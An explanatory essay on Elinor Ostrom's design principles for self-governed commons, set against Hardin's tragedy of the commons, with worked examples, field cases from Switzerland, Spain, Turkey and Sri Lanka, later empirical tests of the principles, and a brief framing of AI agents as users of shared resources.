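# Ostrom's design principles for self-governed commons and their transfer to AI agents

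## What is a commons, and why did Hardin expect its ruin?

A commons is a resource that many people use together, such as a fishing ground, a mountain pasture or the water in an irrigation canal. For much of the twentieth century, economists and officials expected users to exhaust a commons unless a government or a private owner controlled it. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found many communities that had kept fisheries, pastures and canals productive for generations under their own rules. She described eight features these communities shared and called them design principles. Researchers now ask whether similar arrangements could govern groups of AI agents that share resources. Ostrom's work and this newer research both respond to an argument that the biologist Garrett Hardin published in 1968, which depends on what kind of good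 a commons is.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by whether one person's use leaves less for the next. In 1954 Paul Samuelson divided goods into just two classes, private and public. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added a fourth class, common-pool resources, in 1977.

| | Each use leaves less for others | Use leaves others about as much as before |
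|---|---|---|
| **Costly to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater, irrigation systems | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, knowledge |
| **Cheap to keep people out** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Club goods: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) defines common-pool resources to include both natural resources, such as lakes, and man-made ones, such as canals. People who contribute nothing to the upkeep of such a resource can still use it, as with a public good, but whatever one person takes is no longer available to others, as with a private good. Fishing can therefore deplete a fishery, whereas a weather forecast remains available however many people read it.

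The resource is a stock, such as the fish in a lake or the water in an aquifer. People take a flow of units from the stock, and taking those units is called appropriation. Users share the stock, but only one of them gets each fish. If the stock renews itself, the sustainable yield is the amount people can take each period without shrinking it.

A common-pool resource can belong to a state, a single person or a village, or it can have no owner. Writers long used "common property" for both village-owned and unowned resources. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that calling an unowned resource property was a contradiction in terms, because property means that somebody may keep others out. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude anyone or to limit use, as on the high seas at the time they wrote. Common property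 is owned or managed by a defined group under shared rules, and outsiders have no claim to it.

Old European grazing commons were of the second kind. Villages fixed the first and last day of the grazing season, and an owner could bring only as many animals as he could feed through the winter from his own land. Where that rule still allowed too many animals, the village set a quota for each household, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The English called this stinting.

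### The herdsman's arithmetic

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a different pasture, one "open to all". In the terms above, this is an open-access pasture. Hardin conceded in a later essay, available online from the Garrett Hardin Society, that he should have written "unmanaged".

For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep the numbers of people and cattle below what the land can support. Then peace comes, and the numbers grow until the pasture is full. Each herdsman now asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, so his gain is nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that the other cattle need, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons this way each time he considers another animal, so they all keep adding them, and Hardin concluded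 that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

Taken literally, Hardin's numbers do not produce a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 cancel and the herdsmen as a group break even. Ruin requires that one more animal destroy more than it brings in, which is plausible on a full pasture. Let *d* be the total damage that the animal does, measured in units of the owner's gain, and let *n* be the number of herdsmen, all with herds of the same size. The group loses when *d* exceeds 1, but the owner bears only *d*/*n*, so he stops adding animals only when *d* exceeds *n*. When *d* is between 1 and *n*, he profits while the group loses, and this range widens as the group grows. With a hundred herdsmen, for example, an owner still profits from adding an animal that does fifty times as much damage as he gains from it.

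Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner dumps his waste because his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. Hardin also rejected the most obvious remedy, an appeal to conscience. He argued that when some people respond by holding back, those who ignore the appeal take what is left and, over time, prosper at their expense.

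Hardin's real subject was population, though readers mostly remembered the pasture example. Banner (2018), in *The Banality of the Commons*, counts five short paragraphs on the pasture in a six-page article written to argue for limits on childbearing.

### Older versions of the argument

The idea is older than Hardin. Aristotle observed that people take the least care of what belongs to the greatest number. Walter Blith, an English writer on farming, complained in 1652 that on commons with no limit on grazing, every man put out as many beasts as he could get. He reckoned that a pasture worth £300 in common would be worth nearly £1,000 if fenced.

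Hardin took the example of cattle on a common from William Forster Lloyd, who held the chair of political economy at Oxford and published two lectures on population in 1833. Lloyd began with two people who share a purse. Each spends a guinea as freely as he would spend half a guinea of his own, because the other bears half the loss. With enough partners, the motive for thrift disappears. Similarly, extra animals in a man's own field eat what his other animals would have eaten, but on a common most of what they eat would have fed other people's animals. As Banner explains, Lloyd was answering Thomas Malthus, who had blamed overpopulation on passion overcoming reason. Lloyd replied that perfectly prudent people would produce the same result, and that the fault might lie in how a society is arranged. This is still the most important part of the argument, because it implies that making individuals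 better or cleverer would not solve the problem.

The economist H. Scott Gordon applied the reasoning to the sea in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He traced overfishing to the fishery's failure to yield economic rent, meaning the surplus over costs that an owner could collect. While boats earn more than they cost to run, more boats arrive, until the surplus is gone. A fisherman who leaves a fish to grow has no assurance of finding it tomorrow. Gordon's title calls an open-access fishery common property, the usage that Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop attacked. According to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), economists usually credit Gordon and Anthony Scott with the first statement of the modern theory. Hardin mentions neither, and in Banner's judgement he mainly added a name for the theory.

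### A lake with a hundred fish

A small example makes the mechanism easier to follow. A lake holds at most 100 fish. In each round the users take their catch, and the fish that remain then double in number, up to the limit of 100. If *S* is the stock at the start of a round and *H* the total catch, the next round starts with

*S*′ = min(100, 2 × (*S* − *H*)).

Five people fish there. If each takes 10, the catch is 50, the remaining 50 double, and the lake is full again. They can repeat this indefinitely, so 50 is the sustainable yield of the full lake.

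Now one of them takes 20 each round while the other four keep to 10.

| Round | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left | Fish after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the third round the five try to take 60 fish, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. If they divide those 40 in proportion to what each tried to take, the heavy user ends with about 53 fish in total and the others with about 27 each. Had everyone kept to 10 a round, the heavy user would not have passed 53 until the sixth round, so a person who looks only five rounds ahead does better by emptying the lake. The other four are already worse off by the third round.

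A single lapse is enough to ruin this lake if nobody reacts to it. Suppose the heavy user takes 20 fish once and then returns to 10. The second round starts with 80 fish, and a catch of 50, which would have been harmless a round earlier, leaves 30. The third round starts with 60 fish and the fourth with only 20, which the five users then catch. To prevent this, they must cut their joint catch to 30 in the second round, or 6 each.

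We can now work out Hardin's sum in fish. The heavy user gains 10 in the first round. In the second, all five users give up 4 each, 20 in total, to refill the lake. The heavy user ends up 6 fish ahead, each of the other four is 4 behind, and the group has lost 10. In the notation above, *d* is 2 and *n* is 5, well inside the range where overuse benefits the individual and harms the group.

The lake also illustrates a less-quoted remark of Hardin's, that the morality of an act depends on "the state of the system at the time it is performed". His example was the early nineteenth-century plainsman who killed a bison, ate the tongue and left the rest. This did little harm when the herds were vast, but it would be appalling with only a few thousand bison left. Similarly, if three people shared the lake, one of them could take 20 every round and the stock would refill each time, but with five people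 the same catch destroys it.

### What the argument takes for granted

Theorists often restate Hardin's story as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Ostrom (1990) gives a version with two herders in the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*. If each grazes half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, whether the other holds back (11 rather than 10) or overgrazes too (0 rather than −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing.

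The result follows only because the game assumes that the herders cannot talk to each other, or that nothing they say is binding. On a real lake, the five would meet at the landing stage and have reason to discuss the problem after the first bad round.

The five fishers also cannot keep anyone out, which matters even when all of them behave well. If a sixth joins and takes only 10, the catch is again 60 and the lake is fished out as quickly as before.

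Hardin's pasture also has no institution, meaning a set of rules that a group actually follows, together with its means of making, monitoring and enforcing them. Nobody has set a limit on grazing, and nobody counts the animals or penalizes overgrazing.

Last, Hardin's model omits a shared future. His herdsman weighs one animal at a time and never considers how the others will respond next season. In the standard theory, adding a future hardly helps if everyone knows when it will end. Fish left in the lake after the final round are worth nothing to anyone, so the five take everything in that round. Restraint in the round before therefore brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The people in these models are also, in Ostrom's phrase, "norm-free maximizers of immediate gains", who feel no obligation to keep a promise.

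Prisoners in separate cells cannot change such conditions. Fishers or herders may be able to, but that has to be checked in each case because it can differ from one lake to the next. Ostrom objected that policymakers assumed the conditions were fixed everywhere and concluded that only outside intervention could prevent ruin.

### Two remedies

Hardin offered two solutions, and each supplies something the open commons lacks. Private ownership supplies exclusion. A sole owner of the lake would leave 50 fish every round without being told to, because each fish he leaves, up to that number, becomes two that only he can catch. State control supplies rules, through laws, taxes and fines. In 1968 Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. His examples were government measures such as taxes, parking meters and the law against bank robbery, though the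 phrase sounds close to self-government. Ostrom reports that by 1978 he saw only two options, "a private enterprise system" or "socialism".

In theory, state control works if the state can identify overgrazers accurately enough. In the two-herder game, Ostrom lets an agency fine overgrazers 2 units. If it never errs, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour earns 9 instead of 11, while restraint earns 10, so both herders hold back. If the agency judges each herder correctly only with probability *p*, it fines an innocent one with probability 1 − *p*. The expected fine is then 2*p* for overgrazing and 2(1 − *p*) for restraint. The difference must exceed the 1 unit gained by overgrazing, so *p* must be above 0.75. At 0.7, both herders overgraze and each ends with −1.4 after expected fines, which is worse than having no agency.

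Real agencies have often known less than that. Ostrom notes that many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, then lacked the money and staff to monitor them. Local limits on use lost their legal standing and nothing effective replaced them, so resources that the state legally owned became, in effect, open access.

Private ownership also has problems. Suppose two herders fence a meadow in half, and rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year. Each herder will sometimes have spare grass and sometimes starving cattle, a risk they shared when the meadow was undivided. Fish and flowing water can't be kept behind fences at all. Division can fail even where it is easy. In parts of western Germany and Switzerland, villagers split some of their common forests into private woodlots. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop found that these plots were generally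 too small for efficient forestry and declined until governments stepped in, while some of the forests that stayed in common became models of good management.

### AI agents as users of a commons

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time toward a goal someone has set. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and to follow instructions. An operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it, may run many at once. These agents and those of other operators draw on shared computing budgets, change the same code repositories (the stores that hold a program's files), compete for slots in booking systems and send requests to public websites. When one agent takes an hour of computing time or a dentist's appointment, the others can no longer have it, and a website meant for the public cannot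 easily shut agents out.

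## What did Ostrom find in commons that last?

Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other, cannot keep newcomers out and have no way to make a rule. Ostrom looked for places where users could do all three. Anthropologists, historians, engineers and foresters had already spent years recording who took what from shared pastures, canals and fisheries, and under which rules. But they often published in obscure places and seldom cited anyone outside their discipline or region. When her colleagues at Indiana University began collecting references in the 1980s, they quickly found nearly 1,000 cases, and by 1989 the list was approaching 5,000.

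### Comparing success with failure

Ostrom's group kept only studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. For *Governing the Commons*, she chose a small number to compare closely. One set was made up of mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, where users had governed themselves for between a century and a millennium. She called these institutions robust, though their users had revised the rules over time through their own procedures. She compared them with failures, where too many users had wiped out the profits, fights dragged on or the resource was deteriorating. A few fragile cases still worked, but she would not predict that they would last.

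Ostrom first looked for specific rules that all the successful commons shared. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled spending "weeks and weeks" on the cases and thinking she was "a dope" because she found none. Japanese villages gave rights to households, a Swiss village gave them to its citizens, and in eastern Spain the right to water came with the land. So she asked what these different rules had in common at a more general level, and whether the failed commons lacked it. She called the answers design principles, although she doubted that the farmers and fishers had them in mind, noting that some good painters have never studied the principles of painting.

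### Cows in Törbel, water in Valencia

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pastures and the forests. In 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate the shared land. The anthropologist Robert Netting, on whose fieldwork Ostrom relied, found that the villagers had known both kinds of ownership for at least five centuries and had matched each to a kind of land. They shared the land that had low, unpredictable yields and was useful only in large pieces.

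Since 1517, Törbel's wintering rule has let owners graze only as many cows in summer as they can feed through the winter. The rule is easy to enforce because somebody has to count the cows anyway, as soon as hired herdsmen have taken them up the mountain, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The official in charge can fine anyone over the limit, and he keeps half the fine.

To share out timber, the villagers first have a forester mark the trees that are ready. The households then form teams to cut the trees, haul them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and draw lots for the piles. Nobody gains by making one pile bigger, because nobody knows in advance which pile they will get. Nobody may cut trees at any other time of year, so anyone who does is easy to recognise as a thief.

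Farmers in Valencia, on the dry east coast of Spain, share the water of the Turia River. It irrigates about 16,000 hectares, where more than four farms in five are smaller than one hectare. The farmers along each of seven main canals run their own canal and elect its chief officer, the syndic, who must farm there himself. When water is low, which is most of the time, they take turns as it passes down the canal. Each farmer opens his gate when the water reaches him, takes what his crops need without wasting any, and lets the rest flow to the next farmer. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the officials give water first to the crops that need it most and limit how long each farmer may draw.

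Irrigators in Castellón, another Spanish irrigation district with similar rules, seem to have rarely stolen water, even though stealing in a dry spell could save a whole season's crop. Ostrom estimated how often they cheated from two surviving books of fines, for 1443 and 1486. About 1,000 irrigators each had a turn roughly every two weeks, which gave each of them some 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 illegal takings a year, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some, but even if they missed three thefts for every one they caught, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

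### Fishing by turns in Alanya and Mawelle

About 100 fishers work the waters off Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, mostly in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, and spending heavily to beat each other to the best spots. The local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a better system by trial and error. Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence and name every usable site, spacing the sites so that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from January to May, so everyone gets an equal chance at the fish migrating along the coast.

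The fishers of Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, had an equally clever rotation but still ruined their fishery. They caught anchovies and similar fish with half-mile nets hauled in from the beach, which had room for two nets at a time. One launching place gave the biggest catches, the other gave steadier ones, and the first haul of the day was usually the best. The owners therefore followed a fixed order that gave each net a turn at the dawn haul in both places. Three men were murdered in the village during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there, but he never saw a quarrel over whose net came next.

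The fishers could not limit the number of nets. The beach had work for 20 or 30, but by 1971 there were about 100, and the average net went into the water seven times a year. Families had the incentive Hardin described to keep adding nets. With 20 nets of eight shares each, one share brought in 1/160 of the year's catch. If two sons inherited it jointly, each got 1/320. If one of them instead took a share in a twenty-first net, each got 1/168. The family's part of the catch nearly doubled, while every other shareholder's part fell by about 5 per cent.

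A 1933 law froze the number of nets at 32, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory made fresh fish far more valuable, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. After the fishers petitioned repeatedly, an official agreed in 1946 to stop at 77, and growth slowed for a while. In 1964 a local entrepreneur enlisted his member of parliament, a rival enlisted an opposition candidate, and between them they added 24 nets. The established owners tried to skip the new nets in the rotation. The two sides fought at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

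### The eight principles

Ostrom's first principle is clear boundaries for the resource and for the group that may use it. Without them, people who limit their own use or repair a canal may be doing it for the benefit of strangers. Under Törbel's law, an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture. Users also have to know where the boundaries are. In Ingram and Hong, Ostrom mentions a Guatemalan reserve whose borders appear on many maps and tourist brochures. Almost 80 per cent of the farmers surveyed in one nearby community knew nothing about the reserve or its borders.

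A closed group can still take too much, so it also needs limits on use. Under the second principle, these limits fit local conditions, and what people take is proportional to the labour, money or materials they put in. Otherwise the rules waste the resource or seem unfair, and people stop obeying them. The Spanish districts lie close together, yet each shares its water differently. In Valencia, a farmer takes what he needs when his turn comes. In Murcia, which is drier, he gets a fixed length of time. Alicante has had a dam since 1594, so its officials know how much water is stored, and farmers there can buy hours of water at a Sunday auction.

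The third principle, collective choice, is that most of the people subject to the day-to-day rules can take part in changing them. Users are the first to notice when a river shifts or a rule stops working, and they know things an official would take years to learn. Ostrom points out that a government would have had to employ staff to fish at Alanya full time in order to draw the map of fishing sites there.

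It is harder to keep a rule than to agree to it, especially when your crop is dying and the neighbour's water is running past. All the long-lasting groups therefore had monitoring, the fourth principle, rather than relying on good character alone. The monitors checked both the resource and its users, and were either users themselves or accountable to them. Some Japanese villages hired young men to patrol the common forest on horseback, in pairs. In Valencia, farmers pay guards to patrol the canals and watch how the guards do their job.

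The next principle is graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious violations. They let a group respond to every offence without alienating someone who broke a rule once. A Japanese patrolman who caught an occasional trespasser might demand only some sake. For worse offences, the village kept the stolen harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. In the most serious cases, it could shun or banish him. In Castellón, most fines were a few pennies.

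The sixth principle is a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes, because even honest people disagree about what a rule means. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal. Irrigators could disagree about whether a nine-year-old counts or whether four hours is a day's work. If some families get away with sending children, the others will soon do the same and the canal will silt up. Valencia's water court has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for centuries, and it decides each case on the spot, without lawyers. Fishers in Alanya settle their disputes in the coffeehouse.

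The seventh principle is that governments must at least not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a rule can appeal to officials against it, as the net-builders of Mawelle did. In Ingram and Hong, Ostrom adds that groups without such recognition have had to rely almost entirely on unanimous consent to change their rules, since a single disgruntled member could call in the authorities. Alanya's fishers file their list of sites with the mayor and the local police each year, which gives it some official standing.

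Large resources need an eighth principle, nested layers, in which small groups handle local matters and larger bodies handle what the groups share. On the Bacarra-Vintar River in the Philippines, nine irrigation societies depend on one dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys at least once a year and sometimes three or four times. Each society looks after its own canals. A joint board decides when to rebuild the dam and divides the work into sections according to the size of the teams, so each team can see whether the others are keeping up. In 1980 members were expected to do an average of about 39 days of unpaid work, and they turned up for about 94 per cent of it.

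Ostrom scored every case in the book on these principles. Her scores for four of them were:

| | Törbel | Valencia | Alanya | Mawelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rules fit local conditions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Collective choice | yes | yes | weak | no |
| Monitoring | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Graduated sanctions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheap conflict resolution | yes | yes | weak | no |
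| Recognised right to organise | yes | yes | weak | no |
| Nested layers | not relevant | yes | not relevant | no |
| **Result** | robust | robust | fragile | failed |

Alanya counts as fragile because its rules divide up the fishing sites but don't limit the number of fishers. If many more people wanted to fish there, it could fail as Mawelle did.

Törbel and Valencia met every principle, but this proves little because Ostrom drew the principles from those cases. The failures are better evidence, and none of them had more than three of the eight principles. Three groundwater basins near Los Angeles appear in her list twice. They had two of the principles when their users were competing to pump out the water, and all eight after the users organised. The geology, at least, was the same both times. Still, the list has only 14 entries, and Ostrom both devised the principles and scored the cases.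 Other researchers have since tested the principles on many more cases.

### Why people keep rules they could break

Suppose a farmer gains *C* by keeping to the rules today and *B* by breaking them, and faces a penalty *S* if someone catches him. If he expects to get caught and cares only about today's gain, he obeys when

*C* > *B* − *S*.

In Castellón, the fine *S* was a few pennies, while the gain from stealing water, *B*, could be an entire crop. By this calculation, an irrigator should have stolen even if he was certain to be caught, yet very few did. Fear of the fine cannot explain why the rest didn't steal.

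Ostrom found a better explanation in the political scientist Margaret Levi's work on taxes. Levi argued that most people pay willingly as long as they believe others are paying too and the government is delivering what it promised. She called this "quasi-voluntary" compliance because people mostly choose to pay, but those who refuse face penalties. The penalties reassure the rest that others aren't taking advantage of them. Ostrom thought that users of a commons make a similar commitment to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, if most of the others do.

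A commitment like this is only possible if people can find out what the others are doing, so somebody has to check. The people in these cases did watch each other, although theorists had expected that nobody would. The theorists reasoned that watching and punishing take effort and make enemies, while everyone enjoys the benefit, so each person would rather leave the job to someone else. This problem is called second-order free-riding. Ostrom concluded that watching must be less of a burden to these people, or benefit them more, than the theory assumed.

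Taking turns is one way to make monitoring easy. In Valencia, the next farmer in line waits by the canal because he will miss his turn if he isn't there when the water comes. He wants to start early and the farmer before him wants to finish late, so each watches the other without any extra work. At Alanya, anyone who sneaks off to a good fishing site will find the fisher whose turn it is already there, and the others will support that fisher because they want their own turns respected. This depends on cheating that takes something from a particular person who is nearby. When people steal a little wood from a large forest, the loss is spread over the whole village, so no one person has a reason to stand guard. That may be why some Japanese villages needed patrols.

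Monitors were also rewarded. In the Spanish districts, whoever reported a theft received a third of the fine, and Japanese patrolmen drank the sake they collected as fines. Ostrom thought the information monitors gained was valuable too. A farmer who sees no cheating learns that he can safely keep following the rules. Most theoretical models omit this benefit because they assume that everyone already knows what the others did in the last round.

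This also helps explain why a small first penalty can be enough. It shows the offender that people noticed and would probably notice if others broke the rules, and it puts his reputation at risk. A heavy fine for one bad week might turn a normally reliable neighbour against the whole system. Repeat offenders are a bigger threat because they give everyone else a reason to stop obeying, so their penalties rise.

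Sometimes people break a rule because the rule itself is flawed. A patrolman in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of some leading families, cutting poles in the closed forest. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village asked them to donate to the school.

Ostrom found no commons in the field where a single violation ended cooperation for good, as it does in some mathematical models. During the 1930s depression, almost everyone in one Japanese village was taking wood illegally. The inspectors kept quiet because they saw that people were desperate and expected the hardship to pass, and the forest survived. In another village, a drought made stealing water so tempting, and so harmful to everyone else, that all the men patrolled the dikes together every night until it ended. How much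 cheating a group can tolerate seems to depend on how much harm it does and how long people expect it to last. Ostrom inferred all these motives from what people did, and experimenters have since tested some of them in the laboratory.

### Rules for changing the rules

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, including whose turn it is, how much each user may take and what happens if they take more. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. On a Valencian canal, for example, the farmers elect a committee that decides when to close the canal for repairs. Constitutional rules determine who has a say and how the decision-making bodies work, such as how many members a council has.

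Rules at the deeper levels are harder to change, which lets people plan ahead but can also make them slow to adapt. When wages rose in Switzerland, villages that required everyone's consent to change their rules adapted more slowly than the others. Much can also depend on who may vote, which is set at the constitutional level. In Alicante, a farmer had to own 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, but 63 per cent of the farms were smaller than one hectare. On those figures, most farms were too small to carry a vote, so it is hard to see why Ostrom gave Alicante a plain "yes" for collective choice.

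Her three levels also help explain what happened at Mawelle. The fishers ran their operational rules very well, but they could no longer change the rules themselves after the government wrote the rotation into law in 1933. When fish prices rose sharply and they needed a firm limit on nets, only officials could set one. Ostrom describes people in this position as "stuck in a single-tier world".

### Why the principles are no blueprint

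In 1990 Ostrom called her list "still quite speculative" and would not say that a commons needed every item to survive. The principles also leave most practical questions open. They call for rules that fit the place but don't specify whether to auction the water or take turns with it. She thought the successful groups had lasted partly because their rules differed, each set using the particular features of its own river or mountain. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she wrote that "'One size fits all' policies are not effective."

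Water users in the Mojave Desert tried to repeat what had worked near Los Angeles. They set up a water agency, which hired a lawyer from the earlier cases and went to court to settle everyone's rights at once. But the agency treated the region as a single basin when it had fifteen, some of them unconnected, and the users did not even agree on which parts were short of water. The lawsuit stopped in 1974 with nothing settled.

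Ostrom did not claim that the lasting institutions were the best possible. The Philippine societies could have grown more rice by sending more water downstream. But they would then have had to renegotiate who owed how much work on the dam, and the downstream farmers might not have been able to do their new share of the work.

The successful communities shared other features besides the eight principles. Their populations were stable, people expected their children to farm the same land, a good reputation mattered, and no great differences of wealth or ethnicity divided them. Any of these might partly explain their success. Some critics wanted such conditions added to the list. Ostrom replied in Ingram and Hong that these conditions help to explain whether people organise in the first place, while the principles explain whether the institutions they build will last. That distinction is reasonable,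 but it weakens some of her own evidence. Two of her failed cases, the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, were large and split between groups with different boats and interests. The fishers there never managed to set up effective rules at all, so these cases provide little evidence about what makes an institution last.

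## How well do the principles hold up in the field?

Ostrom chose and scored her own 14 cases, so her principles needed a test on cases that other people had picked. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) collected 91 studies relevant to the principles from the two decades after her book. The three worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and thanked her for her comments, so they were not complete outsiders.

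### Ninety-one studies

The team scored each study from 1, for highly unsupportive, to 5, for highly supportive. Two people scored every study, and if they disagreed, the lower score counted. The average was 3.73, just below the 4 that indicated moderate support. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85, statistical studies 3.50, and nine purely theoretical papers 2.33. Thirty-one of the studies never mentioned the principles and were at least as supportive as the rest, so researchers were probably not finding the principles just because they were looking for them.

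To compare the principles, the team took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded which principles each community met and whether it had managed its resource well over the long term or had clearly failed. Three of the principles combine two conditions that a community can meet separately, so the team split them. For example, a village may know who its members are but not where its forest ends. Its rules may suit the local river but give the least water to the people who do the most work on the canal. It may also have monitors who aren't accountable to the users.

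In the table below, a case supports a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it. The last column gives the ratio of supporting to opposing cases.

| | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
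| Benefits proportional to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
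| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it, but some distinguish successful commons from failed ones much better than others. About two thirds of the failed commons had government recognition or nested layers, so these alone did not prevent failure. They can still matter a great deal in a particular place. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) concluded that a community-run fishery was less robust because it lacked links to institutions at other levels.

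Many failed commons had monitors, but only one of nine had monitors who answered to the users. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference. In Jylachitti, the households paid two guards and supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the villagers did not supervise them. Overcutting was becoming a problem there by the end of the study. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, however, because the Dhulikhel authorities had also banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected.

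The highest ratios in the table are based on few cases. Only 22 of the 77 case descriptions had enough information about proportional benefits to count, and only 38 had enough about whether monitors answered to users. The missing information may also make the principles look better supported than they are. Someone explaining why a commons failed has a reason to mention that its monitors were unaccountable, but may not mention monitors who did answer to users.

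Cox and colleagues' final list also splits monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource. They cite a study of four American oyster fisheries, in which the two that surveyed their stocks seemed more sustainable. Users who all keep to their limits can still exhaust a stock if nobody notices that it has shrunk, as in the lake with a hundred fish.

### Which principles work together

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) went back to 69 of the same cases: 24 irrigation systems, 20 fisheries and 25 forests. They applied a stricter test of success, which required the resource to be in good condition and the users to be free of serious conflict and distrust, and 39 cases passed. The successful commons had an average of 8.7 of the 11 items in the table, compared with 4.3 for the others.

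| | Succeeded with fewer than six items | Succeeded with more than nine |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 30% | 86% |
| Fisheries | 0% | 100% |
| Forests | 20% | 83% |

The paper's text gives 100 per cent for all three in the last column, which doesn't match these figures, but the pattern is clear either way.

The team then used qualitative comparative analysis, recording each principle as present or absent in each case and looking for the smallest combinations that led to success. Only 27 cases had the complete records this required. Among these, four different combinations led to success, and no single principle was enough. Most combinations included clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and low-cost conflict resolution. The failures typically lacked proportional benefits, rules that fit local conditions, accountable monitors and graduated sanctions.

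Irrigation systems and forests could succeed when they lacked only nested layers or only collective choice. The successful fisheries had all 11 items, but this comparison could include at most seven of the 20 fisheries, because the other 13 lacked information on whether the monitors were accountable.

Baggio and colleagues explain the differences between resources by how far the resource moves and how much equipment people need to use it. On a canal, monitoring is easy and works well because farmers at the far end can look upstream to see why they have no water. In forests, where the resource stays in place, it matters most that the guards answer to the villagers. In fisheries, clear boundaries around the users matter most, because fish and boats both move and it is easier to control who may fish than to check what everyone catches. Mawelle fits this explanation, since its fishers kept order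 on the beach but could not stop new nets from joining. The categories are crude, though, because the study counts both oysters, which hardly move, and tuna, which cross oceans, as fisheries.

This test was not independent because it used cases that Cox's team had already collected. The two teams coded some of those cases differently, so the second team called for better guidelines. Its measure of success also drew partly on collective choice and equity among users, which both overlap with the principles. The combinations of principles that the team linked to success changed depending on whether it treated missing information as a yes or a no. Its finding that fit and proportional benefits are important held up better and applied to all three resources.

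### Young institutions and old ones

The principles seem better at describing institutions that have already lasted or failed than at predicting what will happen to new ones. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, reviewed 54 papers covering every inhabited continent and counted institutions as young if they were 15 years old or less. They concluded that one cannot tell from the principles whether a young institution is working, because a fragile one may still develop what it lacks. The fishers of Alanya, for instance, took more than a decade to work out their rotation, so anyone who had scored them in the third year might have concluded that they would fail.

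Gari and colleagues also object to treating survival as success. An institution can last for centuries while its forest gets thinner or its poorer members get very little. Their review found that commons with six or more of the eight principles were generally successful, but this finding is partly circular. When the original researchers had not judged a case by the principles, the reviewers relied on the number of principles present to decide how well it had done.

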